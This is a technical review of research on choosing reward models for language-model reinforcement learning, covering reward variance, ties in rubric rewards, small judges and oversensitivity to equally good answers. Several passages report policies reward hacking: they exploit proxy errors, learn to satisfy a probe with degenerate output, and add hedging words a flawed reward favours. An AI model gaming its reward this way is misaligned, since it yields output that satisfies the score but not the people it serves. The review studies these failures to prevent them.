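Before any trial run, a developer can compute reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for the policy's own answers. Ranking tests don't measure these distances. Computing the variance requires sampled answers and their scores but no labels, so it takes far less work than another accuracy test.

### Reward variance as a score gap

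For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi$ and a reward model $r$, reward variance is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[r(x,y')]\right)^2\right].$$

Razin and colleagues also give it as half the expected squared gap between two answers that the policy writes independently:

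$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right)^2\right].$$

A reward variance of 0.5 therefore means the squared gap between two answers' scores averages 1. In RLOO with two answers per prompt, each answer's advantage is its score minus the other's, so the average squared advantage is twice the reward variance.

Reward variance weights each answer by how often the policy writes it. A reward model can score excellent answers far above terrible ones and still have almost no reward variance for a policy that writes only mediocre ones. Multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so comparisons between reward models need a common scale.

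### Why low variance slows training

The simplest case is a tabular softmax policy. It has a separate adjustable number $\theta_y$ for every possible answer and gives answer $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. If $\bar r$ is the policy's mean score, the expected reward changes with each number at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y \mid x)\left(r(x,y) - \bar r\right).$$

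The bracket is the answer's advantage. If every likely answer scores close to the mean, all these rates are small. Squaring and adding them gives the squared length of the gradient:

$$\|\nabla\|^2 = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2\left(r(x,y) - \bar r\right)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left(r(x,y) - \bar r\right)^2 = \text{Var}[r],$$

because no probability exceeds 1. The steepest available slope is thus at most the standard deviation of the scores, and with low variance the objective is almost flat in every direction. The KL penalty adds no slope at the start, because the policy still equals the reference model and the penalty is at its minimum.

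A real language model shares its parameters among all answers. An earlier theorem showed that, for any model that chooses its tokens through a softmax, the gradient shrinks as reward variance shrinks. Training could still start slowly and then speed up if the gradient grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it cannot, because the higher derivatives shrink as well. The parameters therefore stay near their starting values, and the expected value of any reward, including the ground-truth reward, changes slowly.

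Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time until the expected reward for a prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Their bound is

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\min\left\{1 - e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1 - e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\right\}}{8L^2J^2} \cdot \frac{1}{\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r(x,y)]\right)^{1/3}}.$$

The variance is measured on the initial policy $\pi_0$ and averaged over the training prompts. $L$ is the maximum answer length in tokens, $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient, and $J$ is the largest value, up to time $t_\gamma$, of a measure of how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum training time 10 times longer.

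The proof assumes bounded rewards, exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. It also usually uses an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients and so can partly offset a flat objective. $J$ could in principle grow during training and make up for low variance. Under these assumptions, the bound guarantees slow progress when variance is low, but it does not guarantee fast progress, or any progress on the ground-truth reward, when variance is high.

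### Four answers and two reward models

Suppose that a policy writes four answers to a prompt with equal probability, and that two reward models score them on the same scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Ground-truth reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Ranking accuracy | | 100% | 83% |
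| Reward variance | | 0.000125 | 0.13 |

Reward model A makes no mistakes, while B puts answers 2 and 3 in the wrong order. For a tabular softmax policy, the ground-truth reward initially rises at the rate

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)^2\left(r(x,y) - \bar r\right)\left(r_G(x,y) - \bar r_G\right),$$

where $\bar r_G$ is the policy's mean ground-truth reward. This comes to 0.00104 for A and 0.0292 for B, so B raises the ground-truth reward 28 times faster at the first step. B's scores have 32 times the standard deviation of A's, but they correlate less closely with the ground-truth reward (0.87 instead of 1), and 32 times 0.87 is 28.

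With a KL penalty, A's narrow range of scores also limits the final result. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, even unlimited training with A would raise the average ground-truth reward only from 0.50 to 0.58. Training with B would raise it above 0.99, because B, like A, ranks the best answer first, and its mistake affects only two answers that soon become rare during training.

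### Accuracy does not determine speed

Razin and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any starting policy. For a desired improvement and any length of time, they construct a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes longer than that to achieve the improvement. Like A in the example, this reward model puts the scores in the right order but within a tiny interval.

They pair it with a very inaccurate reward model that trains the policy faster. This model gives the top score to a single good answer and nearly equal low scores to all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. It correctly orders only the pairs that include the good answer, which are at most $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$ of all pairs, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. This limit is half the pairs with four answers and almost none with millions. A more general version of the theorem covers nearly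 every combination of accuracies, so at almost any accuracy some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training.

The guaranteed time for the inaccurate reward model is inversely proportional to the probability that the initial policy writes the good answer. A particular answer of several hundred tokens may have a tiny probability, so "fast" could still mean a very long run. The theorem shows that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model, but it does not show that inaccurate reward models work well in practice.

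A further theorem shows that no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy. Suppose two answers are equally good, and two reward models each give 1 to a different one of them and −1 to everything else. A policy that often writes the first answer and almost never the second learns quickly from the model that rewards the first answer and arbitrarily slowly from the other. The reverse holds for a policy that often writes the second answer and almost never the first, even if both policies start with the same average ground-truth reward.

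Both theorems apply to tabular policies, and their fast cases require a small enough KL coefficient. The general lower bound on training time does not require a tabular policy.

### What normalization cures

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, removes the problem with reward model A. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the $G$ scores in a group, the two kinds of advantage differ only by a factor:

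$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = \frac{G}{G-1}\, s\, A_i^{\text{GRPO}}.$$

The mean squared GRPO advantage is 1 in every group whose scores differ at all. In the example, B therefore no longer benefits from its wider spread, and only the correlation with the ground-truth reward matters. A then leads B by about 15% at the first step.

A narrow but accurate scale is therefore not a disadvantage in GRPO, and the lower bound above does not carry over directly because it concerns the unnormalized objective. But normalization magnifies all differences between scores, including those caused by noise. Suppose that every score also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. This error is negligible in B's scores, but it makes up 44% of the variance in A's and lowers their correlation with the ground-truth reward from 1 to 0.75. With large groups, B would then be ahead by 16%, even though A still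 has no systematic error.

Multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same weakness. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, and the trends stayed the same. They suggest that rescaling might be more useful with more sampled answers per prompt, which make the gradient estimate less noisy. They also mention the option of training the reward model to leave larger gaps between chosen and rejected answers.

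When all answers in a group receive the same score, every advantage is zero, and normalization cannot give the policy a signal. Normalization also makes the advantages in a group of equally good answers with slightly different scores as large as any other group's, so some variance is undesirable.

When each group has only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns any untied pair of scores into +1 and −1, so training uses the order of the scores but not the distance between them.

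### Six reward models for one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that they had first trained on 10,000 example answers. They used ArmoRM, the early RewardBench leader, as the ground-truth reward. They then trained five reward models on prompts from the preference dataset UltraFeedback, using ArmoRM's scores to label the better answer in each pair. The five models differed in how many training prompts had on-policy answers. The other prompts kept their original UltraFeedback answers, which are off-policy because other models wrote them.

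The team built a sixth reward model to have perfect accuracy and low variance by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 for half of the training prompts. Other proportions and divisors produced similar trends.

The policy wrote 10 answers to each of 500 prompts. The team normalized each reward model's 5,000 scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Each model's scores then had a total variance of about 1, so the reward variance below is also roughly the share of the total variance that lies within prompts. For the ground truth, ArmoRM, this share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which policy gradient ignores.

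| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Of the five trained reward models, the one that would do best in a test on UltraFeedback answers has the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

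They then trained the policy with each reward model for six epochs, using RLOO with two answers per prompt and repeating every run three times. The perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies even worked better than training on the ground truth. That lead disappeared with longer training, as the ground-truth reward leveled off sooner under a proxy and could fall as the policy exploited the reward model's errors. Accurate reward models also reached a given ground-truth reward with less KL divergence from the initial policy.

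The constructed reward model leaves half the prompts with almost no signal. GRPO would restore that signal by dividing by the standard deviation, so this comparison shows a weakness only of training without per-group normalization.

#### How well variance predicted improvement

Razin and colleagues correlated the reward models' properties with the improvement after one epoch, and repeated the experiment with four variations on a smaller policy, Pythia-1B. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation. The combined measure is the average of reward variance and accuracy, where accuracy is the average of on-policy and off-policy accuracy.

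| Experiment | Variance and proxy reward | Variance and ground-truth reward | On-policy accuracy and ground-truth reward | Combined measure and ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.71 | −0.28, 0.20 | 0.94, 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.41, 0.43 | 0.29, 0.03 | 0.89, 0.83 |
| Initial policy trained on UltraFeedback | 0.66, 0.49 | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.05, 0.37 | 0.29, 0.37 |
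| Different ground-truth reward | 0.89, 0.77 | 0.39, 0.60 | 0.26, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.71 |
| Scores scaled to equal average variance | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.28, 0.31 | 0.42, 0.54 | 0.81, 0.71 |

Variance predicted the rise in proxy reward well in most of the experiments, as the theory implies. Its correlation with the ground-truth reward was much weaker outside the main experiment (Pearson 0.26 to 0.41). Combining variance with accuracy worked better, which makes sense because fast progress helps only if the reward model roughly agrees with the ground truth. But there is no theory for how to weight the two, and a simple average depends on how the developer scales the scores.

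Each experiment compares only six reward models. With so few, a Spearman correlation must reach 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none of the correlations with ground-truth reward does. The Pearson correlation of 0.83 in the main experiment has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.98.

The choice of the six reward models matters even more than their number. In the main experiment, the five trained models have the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy. Only the sixth, which was constructed, makes the two orders differ. It has perfect accuracy but trains the policy slowly, which lowers the correlation for accuracy, and its low variance raises the correlation for variance. The experiment confirms that an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly, but it cannot establish that variance predicts training results better than on-policy accuracy among reward models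 that developers would normally consider.

The final variation in the table rescales the rewards so that every reward model has the same average variance during training, which gives them all the same lower bound on training time. Compared with the standard Pythia-1B run, the Pearson correlation between the original variance and the ground-truth reward fell from 0.41 to 0.28, while the correlation between on-policy accuracy and the ground-truth reward rose from 0.29 to 0.42. Accuracy should matter more once the variances are equal, but with six reward models, a change of this size could easily be due to chance.

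### Public reward models and several policies

Razin and colleagues also trained six policies with four publicly available reward models. Training lasted two epochs and again used ArmoRM as the ground truth. The table shows the rise in normalized ground-truth reward, averaged over three runs, with the best result for each policy in bold.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
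|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

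The best reward model depends on the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B but had the lowest average for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Still, a developer who chose the RewardBench leader would have done fairly well. It gave the best result for four of the six policies, although its lead for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was smaller than the variation between runs.

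Choosing a reward model by reward variance would have been a mistake. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in proxy reward for every policy, but it produced the smallest rise in ground-truth reward for four of them. Its scores were widely spread but more often ranked answers in the wrong order, with an on-policy accuracy of 64 to 68%, compared with 70 to 76% for the other three models.

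On-policy accuracy was a better guide to choosing a reward model than off-policy accuracy. The reward model with the highest on-policy accuracy gave the best training result, or one within the variation between runs, for four policies. For Llama-3.2-1B, the best reward model tied for the highest on-policy accuracy. The exception was Pythia-2.8B, where RM-Tulu-V2-8B had the highest on-policy accuracy by less than one percentage point but came third in training. Off-policy accuracy on UltraFeedback would have selected RM-Tulu-V2-8B for all six policies, but it was the best choice for only one.

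The variance depends strongly on the policy. For the two instruction-tuned Llama policies, all four reward models had variances between 0.25 and 0.34, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the other policies. These two policies also had much smaller gains in ground-truth reward than the Llama policies without instruction tuning. A developer training an instruction-tuned policy can expect its answers to be harder to separate.

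Razin and colleagues report that the best reward model also varied between policies when they used GRPO. If those runs used two answers per prompt, as in the general setup, normalization would have kept only which answer in each pair scored higher. The differences would then reflect how well each reward model ranked the policy's answers, and would be weak evidence about variance.

### Ties and groups without signal

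Average variance can hide prompts from which the policy learns nothing. This is easiest to see with binary rewards, where an answer either passes or fails. If the policy passes with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$ and the probability that all $G$ answers in a group receive the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Chance that an answer passes | 4 answers per group | 8 answers per group | 16 answers per group |
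|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

With eight answers per group and a pass rate of 90%, every answer has an advantage of zero in 43% of groups. The developer still has to generate and score those answers, but they affect training only through the KL penalty. A pass rate of 10% wastes the same share of groups, because the formula is symmetric in success and failure.

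The formula needs each prompt's own pass rate. If the policy always passes half of the prompts and passes the other half 80% of the time, its average pass rate is also 90%, but 58% of its groups have no signal. Using the overall average instead underestimates this share whenever prompts differ in difficulty this way.

Rubric rewards can take more values than binary scores but fewer than continuous ones. A rubric lists criteria for an answer to a particular prompt, a judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Two answers that meet different criteria of equal weight receive the same reward. A criterion that every answer in the group meets adds the same amount to each reward, so it cannot separate the answers.

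Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, measured how often this happens. Across four datasets and three policies, between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group. To reduce ties, the team replaced the sum of points with a method from educational testing. Each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, and an answer of overall quality $z$ meets it with probability

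$$P_j(z) = \Phi\left(a_j(z - b_j)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts both parameters from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the most probable quality given the full pattern of verdicts and a prior that favors values near zero. Answers that meet the same number of criteria can therefore receive different rewards.

In all 12 combinations of dataset and policy, this method left fewer tied pairs than adding up points did (2% to 58% fewer) and increased the share of variance within prompts, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2. The training results, from one run per condition, were less consistent. Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria on average after training with this method than after training with the sum of points, but Qwen3.5-2B met 0.2 percentage points fewer and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only 0.1 percentage points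 more. Breaking ties gives the training algorithm more differences to work with, but these results do not show that the extra differences reliably improve the policy.

Separation is useful only if it reflects something stable about the answers. To test this, Yazdani and colleagues asked the judge for three independent verdicts on each answer and criterion, then measured the share of answer pairs that stayed separated and kept their order. When they fitted the criterion parameters separately for each rubric, this share was 5.4 percentage points higher with the new method than with scoring by points. The new method's benefit depended on the kind of error. When they added random errors to all criteria, or made the judge more lenient toward answers of a certain length, the plain share of criteria met preserved the original advantages slightly better.

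### A judge that scores every answer alike

Continuous scores can be almost as uninformative as ties. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares judges built from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Most are probes, small classifiers that read an unchanged language model's internal activations and output the probability that an answer meets a criterion. The paper also tests a generative judge, which writes a yes-or-no verdict. GPT-4o provided the reference labels.

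Each judge provided the rewards for training the same policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on science questions using GRPO with four answers per prompt. GPT-4o then graded the trained policies on 100 held-out questions. Before training, the policy scored 0.23. Agreement on the fixed test is measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria.

| Judge | Agreement on fixed test | Score of trained policy (95% interval) | Mean reward late in training | Standard deviation within groups |
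|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.56 (0.49–0.63) | – | – |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.64 (0.57–0.71) | 0.911 | 0.032 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.59 (0.51–0.66) | – | – |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.51 (0.43–0.58) | 1.000 | 0.0005 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.59 (0.52–0.66) | 0.706 | 0.102 |

The judge with the best fixed-test result trained the weakest policy. Late in training, the 8B probe gave all four answers nearly identical scores above 0.95 in every group the team examined. The 1.7B probe and the generative judge did this in only one of eight groups.

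Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe's nearly constant scores left GRPO with too little variation, but GRPO usually divides differences in score by the scores' standard deviation. Dividing by 0.0005 magnifies the differences 2,000 times, so the policy would still receive full-sized updates. Those updates would be driven by differences that may be meaningless, which could be more harmful than no update.

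The team examined the scores at the checkpoint used for the final comparison, after 800 training steps, so it is unclear whether the probe failed to separate the policy's answers from the start or stopped separating them during training. The probe gave nearly full marks to answers from a policy that GPT-4o graded at 0.51, and one answer that GPT-4o graded at zero contained repeated fragments of formatting. The policy may have learned to satisfy the probe, after which all its answers scored alike. Scoring the initial policy's answers would show whether the developer could have seen the problem before training.

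The evidence is also limited. The diagnostic covers only eight groups of four answers per judge, and the comparison includes only one trained policy per judge. The 1.7B probe used in training was fitted on 500 labeled answers, whereas the one in the fixed test was fitted on 2,400, so the test did not measure the same judge that provided the rewards. The study is a good reason to inspect scores on the policy's own answers, but it does not prove that low variance caused the poor result.

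### How to take the measurements

A developer can carry out the basic check in five steps:

1. Take about 500 prompts from the planned training set and sample at least 10 answers to each from the initial policy. The temperature and length limit should match those planned for training. If training will use larger groups, sample at least that many answers.
2. Score every answer with each candidate reward model. For each model, subtract the mean of all its scores and divide by their overall standard deviation.
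3. Compute the variance separately for every prompt, dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of answers minus one. Report the average and the spread across prompts, because an acceptable average can conceal a large block of prompts with almost no variance.
4. Count the share of answer pairs with the same score. For continuous scores, also count pairs whose scores differ by less than a stated tolerance, such as 1% of the overall standard deviation.
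5. Draw groups of the size planned for training and report the share in which all answers are tied, both exactly and within the tolerance.

Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the score variance for a single prompt. If the scores are approximately normal, the standard error of that estimate is nearly half the true variance. Averaging the estimates over 500 prompts reduces this source of error to about 2%, which is small enough to compare candidates. The developer needs more answers per prompt to find individual prompts without signal.

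If a judge can give the same answer different scores, evaluators also need to score a few hundred answers twice to measure how much of the variance comes from this inconsistency. If repeated scores for one answer differ about as much as scores for different answers, the reward variance is mostly noise, which GRPO will magnify.

The training algorithm determines which figure matters most. For RLOO and other methods without per-group normalization, reward variance on the common scale shows how much signal the prompts provide. For GRPO, overall spread matters less than ties, noise and groups without signal.

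None of the experiments establishes a minimum acceptable variance. A candidate with far lower variance than the others, or with many groups without signal, should be rejected or rescaled before training. The choice among the remaining candidates should be based on accuracy on the policy's own answers, since the model with the highest variance in the public reward model experiment had the lowest on-policy accuracy.

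The figures also go out of date during training. As a policy improves, its answers may all pass the same criteria or receive nearly the same score. Repeating steps 2 to 5 on answers from later checkpoints takes little extra work, because the training run has already generated and scored them. If the variance falls, the policy may have mastered the prompts or found answers that the reward model overrates. A small sample of trusted grades can distinguish the two.

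## Testing whether equally good answers get equal scores

Reward variance includes every difference between the scores of a policy's answers, even when the answers are equally good. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the source of the variance matters more than its amount. Score differences between good and bad answers push the policy toward good answers, but differences between equally good answers push it toward something other than quality. The researchers call a reward model oversensitive if it gives equally good answers different scores.

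Random errors would tend to cancel out over many training steps, but oversensitivity does not, because a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time and the policy can learn whatever raises that score. The policy's answers become less diverse if the reward model only favors one of several correct answers to a particular prompt, but if it favors a feature that any answer can have, the policy can add that feature to every answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five strong reward models. They found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and new ones related to the order of answers and the style of particular language models. Any of these biases could lead a reward model to give equally good answers different scores.

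Best-of-N is less affected by the problem, because choosing arbitrarily between two equally good answers does not lower the quality of the result.

### Why accuracy tests miss the problem

RewardBench and five of the six domains of RewardBench 2 assume that one answer to each prompt is better than the others, so they cannot penalize a reward model for giving different scores to equally good answers. Preference training has a similar limitation because every pair needs a chosen and a rejected answer. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that when the two are equally good, the choice reflects personal context, subjective interpretation or bias.

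Accuracy on familiar data leaves many score differences undetermined. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (2023) showed that reward models with similar performance on such data can give very different rewards to a policy's outputs. The resulting policies depended heavily on the random seed used in pretraining.

### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues assume that each answer has a true quality level $u(x,y)$, a whole number, and that answers at the same level are equally good. They then measure two properties separately. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better answer scores higher than a worse one by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

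$$D(\epsilon) = P\left(r(x,y) > r(x,y') + \epsilon \;\middle|\; u(x,y) > u(x,y')\right).$$

Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers receive scores within that tolerance of each other:

$$\text{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\left(|r(x,y) - r(x,y')| \le \epsilon \;\middle|\; u(x,y) = u(x,y')\right).$$

At zero tolerance, ranking accuracy is a weighted average of the two. If a share $q$ of the test pairs are equally good, then

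$$\text{acc} = (1-q)\,D(0) + q\,\text{Spec}(0).$$

Most benchmarks have $q = 0$, so their accuracy is $D(0)$. Suppose instead that 40% of pairs are equally good. A reward model that orders all the other pairs correctly but never gives two answers exactly the same score would have an accuracy of 60%.

Neither measure is useful alone. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has perfect specificity but no discriminative ability. Malik and colleagues observed a milder version of this when language models rated answers from 1 to 10 and often gave several of the four candidates the same rating.

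#### A reward model with perfect ranking

A simple case shows how a reward model can rank perfectly and still be oversensitive. Let its score be

$$r(x,y) = s\,u(x,y) + d + \eta(x,y),$$

where $s$ is the score gap between adjacent quality levels, $d$ is a constant, and $\eta$ is a spurious bonus or penalty spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The spurious part is never large enough to put a worse answer above a better one, so $D(0) = 1$.

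Measure the tolerance in units of $s$, from 0 to 1. The difference between two spurious parts then ranges from −1 to 1 and has a triangular distribution with its peak at zero. An answer one level better than another fails to lead by more than $\epsilon$ only if this difference is below $\epsilon - 1$. That region is a small triangle with area $\epsilon^2/2$, so

$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}.$$

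Two equally good answers differ by more than $\epsilon$ if the difference falls in either tail. Each tail has area $(1-\epsilon)^2/2$, which gives

$$\text{Spec}(\epsilon) = 1 - (1-\epsilon)^2 = \epsilon(2-\epsilon).$$

The average of the two measures is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon - \tfrac34\epsilon^2$, which peaks at $\epsilon = 2/3$:

| Tolerance | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
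| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 1/3 | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

No tolerance raises the average above 5/6. But if there are only two quality levels, replacing each score with 0 or 1 using a cut-off midway between them gives 100% on both measures. This is the theoretical case for discretization, which replaces continuous scores with a few levels. It works only if we know where to put the cut-off and the spurious part of each score stays small.

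### The Wimbledon example

Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". They scored eight answers, six correct and two incorrect, with Skywork V1 and ArmoRM. Seven of them appear below:

| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
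| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the same title together, but Skywork V1 scores them 6.5 points apart. It also scores Farah, a correct answer, lower than Sock, an incorrect one. At a tolerance of 3, the paper reports a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25% for Skywork V1. ArmoRM's scores have a much narrower range, so the paper uses a tolerance of 0.008 and reports 58% and 19%.

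Suppose a policy's four answers are Djokovic, Strýcová, Cabal and Sock. Differences among the three correct answers account for 52% of the variance in Skywork V1's scores. From these scores, GRPO gives Cabal an advantage of −0.77, so training makes that correct answer less likely. With the true rewards, Cabal's advantage would be +0.58, the same as for the other correct answers.

### Grouping scores with Monte Carlo dropout

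A developer does not know the true quality levels during training. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore estimate which scores are too close to distinguish. Their method, reward clustering, works on the group of answers sampled for one prompt and does not retrain the reward model:

1. Score each answer four times, randomly switching off 2% of the network's units each time. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout. The standard deviation of the four scores, $\hat\sigma_i$, serves as an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty about answer $i$.
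2. For every pair of answers, estimate the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen gap $\Delta$. If $\delta$ is the observed difference, $\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\hat\sigma_i^2 + \hat\sigma_j^2}$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, this probability is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta - \delta}{\hat\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta - \delta}{\hat\sigma}\right).$$

3. Merge answers into clusters in which every pair has a probability above a threshold $p^*$.
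4. Rank the clusters by mean score and replace the original scores with consecutive whole numbers.

For Skywork V1, the team used $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$. If both answers have an uncertainty of 2, a difference of 6 gives a probability of 92%, so the method can merge them. A difference of 9 gives 64%, so the method keeps them separate.

Clustering does not help a correct answer that scores close to the incorrect ones. In the group of four above, if the dropout noise is small, Djokovic and Strýcová form the upper cluster and Cabal and Sock the lower one, so Cabal's GRPO advantage falls from −0.77 to −1. For ArmoRM, the team used $\Delta = 0.08$, which is wider than the range of its Wimbledon scores. With little dropout noise, all the answers would receive the same level and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

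It is also unclear how much the dropout contributes. Changing the number of passes from 3 to 12 made almost no difference to the results. Merging scores by a fixed gap alone would take less compute, but none of the paper's baselines does this. Clustering increased the running time of GRPO by 15%.

### Results on the Ties subset

The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 is the obvious place to test whether equally good answers get equal scores, because its prompts have several correct answers. Its official score gives 60% weight to ranking correct answers above incorrect ones and 40% to keeping the gap between those two groups larger than the spread among correct answers. Because the gap only has to be larger than the spread, a reward model can satisfy both conditions and still give correct answers considerably different scores.

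Viswanathan and colleagues applied their own measures to the 102 prompts. They treated all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all incorrect answers as equally bad. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and used a tolerance of 0.10, or about a tenth of the spread. Each cell shows the result before and after clustering:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average | Official Ties score |
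|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

The original scores separate more than half of the equally good pairs, even though all four reward models nearly always rank a correct answer above an incorrect one. This is good evidence that oversensitivity is common, at least on short questions with several answers.

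The benefit of clustering is less certain. It raises the new average for every reward model, but it also lowers every official score, because a single tie between a correct and an incorrect answer makes the whole prompt fail the ranking condition. The size of the improvement for Skywork V1 is also in doubt. Its average without clustering is 70.8. With clustering, the main results give 74.9, but an appendix gives 70.9 for the same default number of dropout passes.

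The official Ties score did not identify the best reward models for PPO in experiments by Malik and colleagues. Their best policy scored 60.7, but the reward model used to train it scored only 40.3 on Ties. Another reward model scored 31.1 on Ties and produced a policy that scored 60.2. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 76.4 on Ties, but its policy scored only 54.5. This may reflect the mismatch in lineage between that reward model and the policy, and the evaluations did not test whether policies still gave varied answers. Even so, a high Ties score alone is not a reason to choose a reward model for policy gradient training.

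### Does reducing oversensitivity improve the policy?

#### A reward for hedging

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the mechanism directly by building reward models with a known flaw. They sampled answers to instruction-following prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and sorted them by whether they completed the task and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Most training pairs contained a correct answer and an incorrect one. The rest contained two correct answers or two incorrect ones, with the hedged answer labeled as better. These spurious pairs made up 10% of one training set and 20% of another.

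Policies trained on the original scores got better at following instructions, then worse. With 20% spurious pairs, they used more and more hedging words and did worse at the task. Clustering limited the hedging and preserved task performance. The decline was milder with 10% spurious pairs. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with 10% but failed badly with 20%.

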